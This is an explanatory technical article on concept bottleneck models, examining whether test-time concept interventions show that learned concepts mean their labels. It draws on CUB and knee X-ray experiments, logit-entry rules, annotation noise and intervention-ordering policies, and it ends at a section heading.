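# Test-time concept interventions as a check on whether concepts mean their labels

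## Concept bottleneck models and the claim that a concept means its label

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that reaches its answer in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, for example, it first predicts a set of named concepts ("black wings", "hooked beak"), then predicts the species from those concepts alone. Researchers were already classifying images by named attributes before deep networks became dominant in computer vision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the present form, along with a simple way to convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on such models, over 80% of which deal only with images.

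Much of the appeal of concept bottleneck models is that a person can change the values in the middle of the calculation. A birder who notices that the model has missed the black wings can enter the right value and watch the species prediction change. A sensible change suggests that the unit labeled "black wings" stands for black wings, but whether that inference holds depends a good deal on what the numbers in the middle layer are and how they were produced.

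### Encoder, predictor and the values between them

Write x for the input, y for the task answer and c for the annotations, that is, the recorded true values of the k concepts for that input. The concept encoder g turns x into predicted concept values ĉ = g(x). The task predictor f turns those into a predicted answer, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). Nothing about x reaches f except through ĉ, and this restriction is the bottleneck. The encoder is typically a large network, while the predictor is most often a single linear layer whose weights a person can read. (Anyone moving between papers should watch the letters. Those above follow Koh and colleagues. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, write h for the encoder and g for the predictor, and Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*,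 swap f and g outright.)

Suppose a toy model distinguishes crows from gulls using three concepts, "black wings", "white belly" and "hooked beak". Its task predictor computes a crow score of 4 × black wings − 3 × white belly − 1 × hooked beak, then converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a photograph of a crow in hard sunlight, with glare on the feathers, the encoder outputs 0.2 for black wings, 0.3 for white belly and 0.1 for hooked beak. The score is 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.2, which gives a crow probability of about 45%, so the model classifies the bird as a gull.

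These concept values are soft, meaning they are real numbers that can fall anywhere between absent and present. Knab and colleagues found that most published models use soft values. They make training easier but are hard to interpret, since 0.3 for "white belly" may reflect uncertainty about whether the belly is white, or may describe a belly that is partly white. Rounding to hard values of 0 or 1 removes the in-between numbers, but it also turns the sunlit crow into three zeros and a score of 0, which makes crow and gull equally likely. A zero is also ambiguous. It can mean weak evidence that the concept is present, positive evidence that it is absent, or no information at all, and a user who sets a concept to zero cannot specify which.

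Many classifiers do not pass probabilities to the predictor. For two of their three training schemes, Koh and colleagues connect the bird predictor to logits, unbounded scores that a sigmoid would turn into probabilities. Other designs represent each concept as a vector. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes all of these designs in the same way by adding a scoring function that computes a probability from whatever representation the concept has. In models that use logits or vectors, "set black wings to 1" requires a rule for converting the 1 into an input that f can take.

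### Three ways to train the two parts

An intervention feeds true concept values to f, so it matters which values f met during training. Write L for the loss on the task answer and Lⱼ for the loss on concept j, with sums running over the training examples. The three schemes that Koh and colleagues compare are:

- Independent training: f minimises Σ L(f(c), y), using the annotations, while g separately minimises Σ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).
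- Sequential training: g learns as above and then stays fixed, and f minimises Σ L(f(g(x)), y), using the predicted concepts.
- Joint training: f and g together minimise Σ [L(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)].

The constant λ sets how much weight joint training gives to predicting the concepts relative to the task. Joint training approaches ordinary training on the task alone as λ shrinks towards zero, and the sequential scheme as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose the value that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for their x-ray models and 0.01 for their bird models.

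An independently trained predictor f learns only from annotations. When a user enters a true value by hand, f gets the kind of number it learned from, whereas the encoder's soft predictions are unfamiliar to it. With sequential training, the true values are the unfamiliar inputs, because f has adapted to the encoder's typical values, including its mistakes. Knab and colleagues warn that edits can then behave unintuitively, because a user does not know what those typical values are. In joint training, the task loss also adjusts the encoder, so a concept's value may shift towards whatever helps with the answer. This is one route to leakage, meaning information in a concept's value beyond what its annotation contains. Independent training therefore looks like the natural choice for testing a model by editing it, though it may require annotations for both parts, and these are often scarce.

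### Where the true values come from

Two datasets recur in this literature. The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB) holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. According to its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, the photographs came from Flickr, and several workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, screened each one. The vocabulary has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, including 15 attributes for belly colour. Caltech warns that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, the image collection on which many encoders are pretrained, including the one in Koh and colleagues' bird models. An encoder may therefore have already been trained on some of the test photographs.

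Each attribute annotation in CUB comes from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and workers can disagree about whether a belly is red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows have black wings in the data, every crow gets "black wings". They then kept only the attributes that hold for at least 10 species, which left the usual set of 112. The vote reduces noise, but the values now describe the species and not the bird in the photograph. A juvenile with different plumage gets the adult's values, and so does a bird whose wings are behind a branch. Every photograph of a species carries the same 112 values, so an intervention that enters them gives the predictor information about the species as well as the picture.

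The other dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running study of knee osteoarthritis that enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, according to NYU Data Catalog's *Osteoarthritis Initiative*. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, each of one knee at one visit. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of severity from 0 to 4, though they merge the two lowest levels. They drop eight of 18 other clinical features because these are absent in at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten concepts cover bone spurs, sclerosis (hardening of the bone) and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Radiologists graded these features for each knee, so two knees with the same overall grade can differ in their concepts. Radiologists also rely on such features to assign the overall grade, so it is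 fairly clear how an expert would use them.

Except for joint space narrowing, OAI recorded the features only for participants who had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee at some point. The prepared data has zeros for everyone else, so a zero can be either a radiologist's reading or a missing value. One radiologist supplied most of the readings.

### What a concept intervention is, and why it looks like evidence

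A concept intervention overwrites one or more predicted concept values at test time and recomputes the task answer. The user replaces ĉ with another vector c′, and the new answer is f(c′), with no retraining. For the sunlit crow, the birder sets "black wings" to 1 and leaves the other two values unchanged. The score becomes 4 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 3.0, the probability of a crow rises to about 95%, and the model gives the right answer.

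The bottleneck makes such an edit informative. Koh and colleagues contrast the bottleneck model with a multitask network, which predicts the concepts and the answer side by side from the same input. Overwriting "black wings" in a multitask network will not change its species prediction, because that prediction is not calculated from the concepts. Even a fully accurate concept list could therefore explain nothing about the answer.

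Researchers commonly judge concept-based models by the accuracy of their answers, the accuracy of their concept predictions, and their intervenability, which is how much task accuracy rises as a user sets more concepts to their annotated values. Espinosa Zarlenga argues for interventions, calling intervenability "an operational test of whether the model correctly uses concepts". The reasoning is that the annotations come from people who know the subject, so if the model's answers improve when it receives their concept values, it presumably gets from concepts to answers in a similar way to them.

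Similar reasoning appears well outside bottleneck models. *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, bases its check on the premise that if a classifier's decision really involves the learned concepts, editing them should change its output systematically. That premise seems right, but a systematic change doesn't show that a concept means its label. Editing a number labeled "black wings" can change the output systematically even if the number actually responds to something else, such as a dark outline against the sky.

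### Three claims in one

"The concept means its label" therefore combines several claims. *Recognition* is the claim that gⱼ(x) tracks the concept in the input, so that it is high when the bird has black wings and low when it does not. The usual estimate is concept accuracy on held-out data. Koh and colleagues hold that the validity of interventions depends on this alignment, but note that an encoder can score well on a skewed validation set by detecting a spurious cue. If nearly all the black-winged birds in the set perch on bare branches, detecting bare branches is enough. Ordinary training does not rule this out because, as Sinha and Zhang observe, it contains no signal that ties a concept to a particular area of the image. Knab and colleagues make a related distinction between concept semantics (choosing the concepts and deciding what they mean) and concept grounding (connecting them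 to patterns in the data). Labeling a unit "black wings" specifies its semantics but does not establish its grounding.

*Use* is the claim that the task predictor treats a concept's value as an expert would treat the concept. A higher "black wings" value should favour crows over gulls. A predictor fails on use if it gives no weight to a perfectly accurate "black wings" value, or if it treats a higher value as favouring gulls over crows. Interventions bear most directly on this claim, because overwriting a concept's value removes the encoder's estimate from the calculation.

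In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give a precise definition that separates recognizing concepts from using them. A model has the "intended semantics" only if its encoder recovers the true concepts, possibly reordered or reversibly recoded, and its predictor undoes any such change and applies the true rule. Either part can fail while the other is right. In their running example, a model receives images of two handwritten digits, which are the concepts, and has to decide whether their sum is odd. If the encoder outputs 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one, the model cannot tell a 7 from a 3, but it still gets every answer right by applying the correct rule for sums.

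Both halves can also fail together. If no training pair has an even digit followed by an odd one, the model can learn to subtract the second parity from the first. This gives the right answer on every training pair but the wrong one whenever an even digit is followed by an odd one. These models learn without concept annotations, which presumably leaves more room for such shortcuts than training on CUB or OAI would, but the distinction also applies to annotated models.

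The remaining claim is *exclusivity*, which means that the value carries no information beyond the concept. Accurate concept predictions do not guarantee this. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training requires each component of the middle layer to predict its concept, and a component that encoded the entire input could meet that requirement. The paper's condition for exclusivity is I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0, where I is mutual information, Zⱼ the component, X the input and Cⱼ the concept. If the concept is "black wings", this means that once one knows whether the wings are black, the component reveals nothing further about the photograph. Suppose an encoder gives "black wings" a value of 0.93 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both values correctly indicate black wings, but a predictor could use the difference between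 them to distinguish the species. Rounding both values to 1 removes this particular difference, which is why Almudévar and colleagues describe hard concept values as an ad hoc way of imposing a real bottleneck.

Philosophical work on neural networks draws some of these distinctions too. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern correlates with the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a version of these criteria by Harding and argues for dropping the last one. The correlation condition is close to recognition. The use condition is weaker than the one above, because it requires only that the information serve the task, not that the model handle it as an expert would. None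 of the conditions corresponds to exclusivity, so a unit could represent black wings in this sense while also carrying information about the shape of the beak. Justifying a label therefore requires more than showing that a network represents the concept.

### An edit to the model, not to the bird

All three claims concern the model and its inputs, not causes in the world. Koh and colleagues write that they intervene on a predicted value "within the model, not on that concept in reality". In their hypothetical example, swelling of the knee correlates strongly with arthritis grade but does not cause arthritis. Inducing swelling in a patient would not change the arthritis, but a model can use swelling as a sign of the disease, so correcting a wrong swelling value can improve its prediction. Likewise, entering "black wings" reasonably moves the toy model towards "crow", although painting a gull's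 wings black does not produce a crow.

Knab and colleagues report that most concept bottleneck models still rely on correlations, so editing a concept does not necessarily correspond to a valid causal manipulation. If someone lowers the value for joint space narrowing and the predicted grade falls, they learn something about how the model computes its grade, but they would need evidence from patients to know whether widening the joint space would help the patient.

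## How an intervention is carried out and scored

To score a model, researchers repeat corrections like the birder's across a whole test set, usually with a program in place of the birder. Koh and colleagues call this program an oracle. For any test image, it looks up a concept's annotation and returns it as the true value. The resulting curve depends on the model, on how researchers feed the oracle's values into it, and on whether those values are correct.

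### The editing loop

For each test image, the program works through these steps:

1. Run the concept encoder and record the unedited answer, f(ĉ).
2. Choose a concept.
3. Overwrite its predicted value with a number that stands for the annotation.
4. Recompute the answer, leaving all earlier edits in place.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget of edits runs out or no concepts remain.

The intervention curve plots the model's accuracy or error, averaged over the test set, against the number of edits. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy or error and ends at the result of a full intervention, which overwrites every concept. For the sunlit crow, the birder's edit changes the classification to crow, and then setting "white belly" to 0 raises the probability of a crow from 95% to 98%. This photograph therefore counts as an error at zero edits and as a success from the first edit on.

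*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna et al., 2025) separates the policy, which picks the concept at step 2, from the strategy, which picks the number at step 3. Two curves are comparable only if they use the same policy, the same strategy and the same definition of an edit. Correcting wing colour, for example, could mean overwriting one yes-or-no attribute or a whole group of them. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo et al., 2023), halving the error on CUB with random selection took 43 single-attribute edits but only 11 group edits. Both counts are nearly 40% of the possible edits of their kind, and group edits look four times as efficient only because each one can overwrite several attributes.

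A common summary of the curve is the area under it, which is larger when gains come early but can hide where one model overtakes another. In Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison on CUB, the best model has an area of 0.970, against 0.967 for the closest fully retrained model, but its task accuracy is higher only after about 20 edits, more than most people would make by hand.

Net accuracy also hides the correct answers that edits break. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports these separately from the errors that edits fix. On CUB, moderately raising the concepts annotated as present lifts accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%, a net gain of 388 photographs. The reported percentages imply that the edits fixed about 827 errors and made about 439 correct answers wrong. Those 439 are worth examining when checking what the concepts mean, because the edits that made them wrong followed the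 annotations.

Two controls are easy to add because they need no new annotations. The first, from the same paper, shuffles which concept receives which edit while preserving the number of positive concepts per image and how often each concept occurs. If shuffled edits help as much as real ones, the gain comes from raising some values, regardless of which concepts they belong to. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) use the second control in *Measuring What Matters*. It replaces the model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1. This corrects nothing, so any change in accuracy comes from swapping soft values for hard ones. On the concept sets they built automatically, accuracy fell about as much under this control as under true corrections, which they take as a sign of leakage.

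### What number to write in

If the task predictor takes hard concept values, the oracle's 0 or 1 replaces the predicted value directly. The same works if it takes probabilities, although some researchers use values slightly above 0 and below 1 for numerical stability. Logits are harder because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For the bird models that take logits, Koh and colleagues set a concept's logit to the 95th percentile of the encoder's logits for that concept over the training images if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent.

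Consider a version of the crow-and-gull model that takes logits. The encoder's probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 become logits of −1.39, −0.85 and −2.20. Let the crow score be 1 × black wings − 0.5 × white belly − 0.3 × hooked beak, which gives −0.30. The annotation for "black wings" is 1, and the effect of entering it depends on the rule:

| Rule for entering "black wings = 1" | Logit written in | Crow score | Crow probability |
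|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −1.39 | −0.30 | 42% |
| 95th percentile, if black wings are rare in training | 0.10 | 1.18 | 77% |
| 95th percentile, if black wings are common in training | 2.50 | 3.58 | 97% |
| Logit of 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.03 | 98% |
| Logit of 0.999 | 6.91 | 7.99 | over 99.9% |

Every edit in the table encodes the same fact about the bird. With 200 species to tell apart instead of two, an extreme logit for one concept could outweigh the evidence from all the other concepts.

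A rare concept can plausibly have a low 95th percentile on CUB, where the usual filter keeps attributes that hold for as few as 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. Even if the encoder ranks every photograph correctly on such an attribute, the 95th percentile falls at the border between birds that have it and birds that lack it. When the oracle marks the attribute as present, the model therefore receives a value that means something like "barely present".

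Models that represent each concept as a vector need another rule. Concept embedding models, a popular design from 2022, compute two vectors from the image for every concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the predicted probability. An intervention sets the mixing weight to 1 or 0. The remaining vector still comes from the image, so it can carry information beyond the concept's value. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested ProbCBM, where an intervention replaces the image-based vector with one of two fixed vectors learned in training. They found that these two vectors are nearly identical for a concept the encoder cannot recognize. Editing such a concept therefore removes the information from the image and adds almost none, and accuracy fell after a few edits even though every edit was correct.

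In stochastic concept bottleneck models, editing one concept can also change others. These models predict a mean logit for each concept and the covariances between concepts. After an edit to one logit, each unedited mean shifts by (covariance ÷ variance of the edited logit) × (value written in − value predicted). If the covariance between "black wings" and "black tail" is 1 and the variance of "black wings" is 2, raising "black wings" by 4 raises "black tail" by 2. Writing in too large a value would therefore distort the unedited concepts too. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) limits this by keeping edited logits inside a confidence region, and on CUB the results hardly depend on the region's width. This suggests that the exact value matters less within a plausible range, at least for models of this type.

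### The objection from Bayes' rule

Almudévar and colleagues object to the idea of recovering a logit from a concept value at all. The encoder's logit z gives the probability of the concept, P(c = 1 | z) = σ(z). An intervention needs the opposite, the distribution of z given c. Running the sigmoid backwards does not supply it, because by Bayes' rule

p(z | c) = P(c | z) p(z) / P(c),

and the inverse sigmoid leaves out p(z), the prior, which is how often the encoder produces each logit in the first place.

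Suppose that 90% of photographs get a "black wings" logit of −3 and 10% get a logit of 2. The sigmoid turns these logits into probabilities of about 0.047 and 0.881. Among birds with black wings, the two logits then occur in the proportion 0.9 × 0.047 to 0.1 × 0.881, so about a third of those birds have a logit of −3 and two thirds have 2. The inverse sigmoid of 1 is infinity, a logit that no photograph produces.

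The percentile rule avoids infinite logits by using values that occur in the training images, but it takes them from all the images, whether or not the concept is present. Using only the images annotated as having black wings would come closer to p(z | c = 1) and would need no extra data. This still would not fully answer the objection, because if z also carries information about, say, the background, the appropriate logit depends on the rest of the photograph as well as the wings. Almudévar and colleagues conclude that an ordinary concept bottleneck model does not define p(z | c).

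An alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model, fixes in advance the values that an intervention writes in. An extra training penalty pulls each component towards 3 when its concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and interventions use the same two numbers. On CUB and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, these models responded better to edits than ordinary concept bottleneck models, whose error could rise as the number of edits grew. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, the methods performed almost equally well. The penalty also removes other information from each component, so it is unclear from these results how much of the improvement came from writing in a better number.

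The violation is a real flaw if the new answer is supposed to be the probability of the species given the photograph and the corrected concept. A user who only wants to see which way f's answer changes can set the concept to any value within its normal range, but the size of the change then means little.

### Ten concepts for a knee

Later work, including that of Almudévar and colleagues, largely follows the protocol Koh and colleagues used in their 2020 experiments. Koh and colleagues' x-ray model treats severity as a number from 0 to 3, so they measure error as root mean square error (RMSE), in grade points. Before any edits, the RMSE was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with sequential or joint training, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network without concepts.

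The task predictor takes the concept grades themselves as input, so the oracle's values directly replace the predicted ones. Koh and colleagues set the order of corrections by correcting each of the ten concepts on its own in the validation data and ranking them by how much this improved the task prediction. They used this order for every knee in the test set. Correcting two concepts cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

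The ranking of the three training schemes changed as Koh and colleagues corrected more concepts. Independent training did slightly worse than the others with no edits and best once all ten concepts had their true values, as one would expect from a predictor trained only on true values. A joint model that gave the concepts a weight of only λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, because their values had drifted away from the annotations.

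Koh and colleagues also replaced the small nonlinear network that computes the grade with a single linear layer. Task and concept accuracy before any corrections hardly changed, but corrections now helped less. They could not explain this. Radiologists may grade knees by something closer to thresholds than to a weighted sum, and the difference may show only once the concept values are accurate enough. The result is a problem for anyone who prefers a linear predictor because its weights are easy to read. It also means that high concept and task accuracy do not guarantee a useful response to corrections.

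Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model could do better than either alone, since a single radiologist supplied most of the values that the oracle wrote in. They add that only studies with people could establish this. The filled-in zeros in OAI are another reason for caution. All the knees that have them belong to the lowest level of the merged scale, so when the oracle "corrects" such a knee, it enters a pattern of zeros that is a strong clue to the grade. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the improvement comes from this.

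### Twenty-eight groups for a bird

On CUB, Koh and colleagues edited groups of related attributes. A person who looks at a wing can name its colour, so the oracle sets all the wing-colour attributes at once. Group edits also remove contradictions. Almudévar and colleagues showed on toy data that encoders which treat a many-valued concept as separate yes-or-no questions can give several values a probability near 1. Editing only "black wings" could therefore leave a high probability for "white wings" in place.

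Before any edits, the error was 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues edited the groups in random order because they had retrained the final models on the validation data, which left no data for ranking the groups. Edits cut the error substantially, but only after several groups had been edited, probably because many of the randomly chosen groups were irrelevant to the bird in question.

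The independently trained model again responded best to edits. Its predictor takes zeros and ones directly, whereas the sequential and joint predictors needed the percentile rule, and Koh and colleagues suspected that this rule partly explained the difference. They trained another joint model with the same λ, but with a task predictor that took probabilities instead of logits. Edits worked better on this model, but its error without any edits was higher, at 0.224 compared with 0.199. They suspect that applying a sigmoid makes training harder. The comparison supports their suspicion about the rule but doesn't prove it, because the two joint models differ in their training as well as in how they receive edits.

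### When the correct values nearly name the species

Because CUB's annotations are majority votes, a full intervention enters the same concept values for every crow. Shin and colleagues found that it reduced the task error on CUB to 0%. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs annotated by domain experts, the error was still about 29% after every concept was set to its annotated value.

The zero on CUB says very little about what the concepts mean. Write c_sj for the annotated value of attribute j in species s. A linear predictor can give each species the score

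Σⱼ (2c_sj − 1) cⱼ − Σⱼ c_sj,

which, for values of 0 and 1, equals minus the number of attributes on which the entered list c differs from the list for species s. The right species scores 0 and every other species scores below 0, provided that no two species share a list. Nothing in this argument depends on the names of the attributes. The 112 columns could hold random codes with bird-like names attached, and a full intervention could still identify every species. It also bypasses the encoder entirely, so it cannot test whether the encoder recognizes anything.

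Partial interventions on CUB are more informative, although each corrected group still narrows down the species. SkinCon is harder partly because two lesions with the same diagnosis can differ in their concepts. Shin and colleagues found the same effect in synthetic data, where varying the concept values within a class raised the error both before and after correction. They also point to relevant concepts missing from SkinCon's list. The right-hand end of a curve is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the annotations describe individuals or classes.

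### Hidden wings and unusual birds

An oracle that uses species lists can also supply the colour of a wing that is out of view. Koh and colleagues wanted to avoid such unrealistic edits. They write in the main text that they replaced a value only if the part was visible, but in the appendix that they set concepts for invisible parts to 0. The difference matters because a 0 for "black wing" means that the wing is not black, rather than that its colour can't be seen.

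Shin and colleagues isolated the effect by using only the CUB photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so edits should have changed nothing. But when concepts for invisible parts were set to zero, the error rose with the number of edits and ended more than seven times as high as it began. A black tern whose wings are out of view still belongs to a species with black wings, so zeroing "black wings" removes a correct and useful value. Leaving the model's predictions for invisible parts unchanged avoids this harm. Zeroing was common when Shin and colleagues wrote, so anyone reproducing an older curve on CUB should check whether the code does it.

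Majority voting also causes problems when the part is visible. Most of the black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model tended to classify these exceptions correctly only if it predicted their underparts as black. An intervention on these birds therefore helps only if it enters the majority value, as the oracle does, even though that value is false. A birder who entered the white that is plainly visible would make the prediction worse. Shin and colleagues warn of similar effects when the concepts include race or gender and the task is, for example, to predict a person's occupation.

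CUB, the most widely used dataset in the field, has imperfect annotations, as do several other common datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues found CUB in 72 of 123 papers published since 2020. Of the ten datasets that appear most often, they list six as having noisy annotations and five as having missing ones.

### People who are unsure or wrong

The person making an edit may not know the right value. The workers who first annotated CUB could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) tried to use those marks in interventions in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*. They had to choose a probability for "probably", and different choices sometimes changed task accuracy dramatically. The marks also don't show which values the annotator doubted. Someone who hesitates between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak may be certain that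 the beak isn't rounded, and spreading the doubt over every shape made the edits much less useful.

To get finer answers, Collins and colleagues asked 89 people to each give probabilities for all 28 attribute groups on two photographs, which produced 4,984 judgements. They chose many photographs that models often misclassify. Most people were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right, though they tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high. A few were badly calibrated. The models performed poorly with these answers, and some edits turned a correct classification into a wrong one. Training on uncertain annotations helped somewhat, but too much uncertainty did harm in simulations.

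Later work puts numbers on plain error. Skirzyński and colleagues built a task of classifying fictional robots by their body parts, so that they knew the true concepts and the true rule. They compared a perfect oracle with a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time, and with a large language model (LLM) that looks at the image and is also right about 80% of the time overall. For the standard concept bottleneck model with the right list of concepts, accuracy was 84.5% without edits and then changed as follows:

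| Concepts corrected per robot | Perfect oracle | Simulated expert | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All uncertain concepts | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

With the simulated expert, the best result comes after a single edit. Further edits presumably replace values that the encoder had right with ones that the expert has wrong. A curve drawn with a perfect oracle would not show this decline. The LLM does worse than an equally accurate expert because it can only guess whether a robot has knees. The encoder has the same weakness, so "has knees" is the concept that most often needs correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the LLM's and the expert's answers for that concept alone, the gains from their edits swapped too. An editor's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much its edits will help.

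Errors in the training annotations limit a model's accuracy even when every concept is corrected at test time. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped a share of the concept annotations in CUB at random before training. After full correction at test time, accuracy was 99.8% for the model trained on clean data, 89.4% with 30% of annotations flipped and 53.1% with 40% flipped, the highest noise level. The last figure is below the 74.3% that the clean model reached without corrections. Correcting the concepts changes the task predictor's inputs but does not repair the distorted weights it learned in training. Different training can reduce the damage. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, under noise, models trained with a preference-based objective mostly respond better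 to interventions than models trained with the usual concept loss.

Park and colleagues also entered wrong values on purpose. Models trained on clean data tolerated a few such mistakes with little loss, but models trained on noisy data did not. The tolerance seems to conflict with a result from Shin and colleagues, who found that a single wrongly predicted concept is associated with a 25% increase in task error on CUB. The likely reason is that Park and colleagues picked concepts at random, whereas an encoder makes its mistakes on difficult photographs, and perhaps on the attributes that separate similar species. A human editor's mistakes are probably more like the encoder's than like random ones, so Park and colleagues' result may overstate how well models tolerate human mistakes.

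Few studies so far have used real editors. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with dermatology expertise a skin model with a slider for each concept. Seven of them made a total of 93 edits, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. In nearly half of the edits, participants tried intermediate values or moved the same slider repeatedly, apparently to see how the model would respond, rather than simply correcting a concept. After the edits, concept values mostly matched the annotations at least as well as before, but the model's diagnoses did not generally improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighs the concepts differently from the people who edit them. If so, this is a failure of use, which interventions should be able to detect, but 12 people and ten images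 are too few to rule out chance.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger studies, with 705 participants in total and only six concepts per task. The studies scored the person's final decision rather than the model's. Participants mostly edited concepts that the model had got wrong. When they had to spot fraudulent emails, they were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's answer alone, and 83% when they could see its concepts, whether or not they could edit them. The studies also included a task of telling two sparrow species apart. Across both studies, being able to edit helped only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and used the controls.

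## Choosing which concepts to edit and in what order

The birder started with "black wings" because the glare on the feathers was easy to notice. A program that edits a whole test set needs an explicit rule for choosing concepts, and so does a clinic where an expert has time to check only three per scan. Researchers designed most intervention policies for the clinic's problem of gaining as much accuracy as possible from a few corrections. People also cite the curves these policies produce as evidence about what concepts mean, but the policies are poorly suited to testing that.

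### How the rules score a concept

A static policy edits concepts in the same order for every input, while a dynamic policy chooses the order separately for each one. The usual baseline is random order. A static policy's order comes from validation data. In their knee experiments, Koh and colleagues ranked concepts by how much correcting each one alone helped. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) chose concepts greedily, starting with the one that helped most on average, then the one that helped most once the first was known, and so on. This keeps a concept from ranking near the top if it carries nearly the same information as one already chosen.

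The other common rules score each concept using the model's predictions for the current input. In the table, ŷ₁ and ŷ₀ are the model's answers with concept j set to 1 and 0, respectively. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and D(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much distribution p differs from q. The table applies five rules from Shin and colleagues to the sunlit crow, for which the encoder predicted 0.2 for black wings, 0.3 for white belly and 0.1 for hooked beak. The contribution row uses the crow score as the only output.

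| Edit first the concept with the... | Score for concept j | Black wings | White belly | Hooked beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty | H(ĉⱼ) | 0.50 | **0.61** | 0.33 |
| Largest contribution | Absolute value of ĉⱼ × ∂f/∂ĉⱼ, summed over outputs | 0.80 | **0.90** | 0.10 |
| Largest expected change | (1 − ĉⱼ) D(ŷ₀‖ŷ) + ĉⱼ D(ŷ₁‖ŷ) | **0.175** | 0.161 | 0.010 |
| Largest expected entropy drop | H(ŷ) − (1 − ĉⱼ) H(ŷ₀) − ĉⱼ H(ŷ₁) | **0.184** | 0.152 | 0.009 |
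| Largest error | Absolute value of ĉⱼ − cⱼ | **0.80** | 0.30 | 0.10 |

(Anyone implementing the entropy rule should check the sign. Shin and colleagues print the formula the other way round, which would put the least useful edits first.)

The uncertainty rule selects "white belly", because 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than 0.2 is. The expected-change rule selects "black wings", even though the encoder is more confident about it, because its weight of 4 means that a mistake there has a large effect on the prediction. The probability of a crow would be 95% with black wings and 27% without them, compared with 9% with a white belly and 67% without one. The contribution rule also uses the weight, but multiplies it by the predicted value, so a concept that the encoder wrongly puts near zero scores low. The largest-error rule finds the real mistake, but it requires the annotations, so it can serve only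 as a benchmark.

Either choice corrects the classification of this photograph, so an accuracy curve would look the same after one edit. But the uncertainty rule leaves the "black wings" value at 0.2 for a bird with black wings, and nobody has tested how the predictor uses that value.

Chauhan and colleagues' own policy, CooP, scores each concept as α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost. They tune the weights on validation data and recompute the score after every edit. Influence is the absolute difference between the current answer's probability now and its expected probability after the edit. Because CooP averages before taking the absolute value, increases and decreases cancel. Editing "black wings" could raise the crow probability by 50 points or lower it by 18, but the expected probability moves by about 4 points, almost exactly as much as for "white belly". If the answer's probability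 were linear in the concept values, every concept would have zero influence. The expected-change rule in the table avoids this cancellation because it averages a divergence, which is never negative.

*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) points out that both approaches look for edits that change the answer, and these edits may not move it towards the correct one.

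### How much the order matters for accuracy

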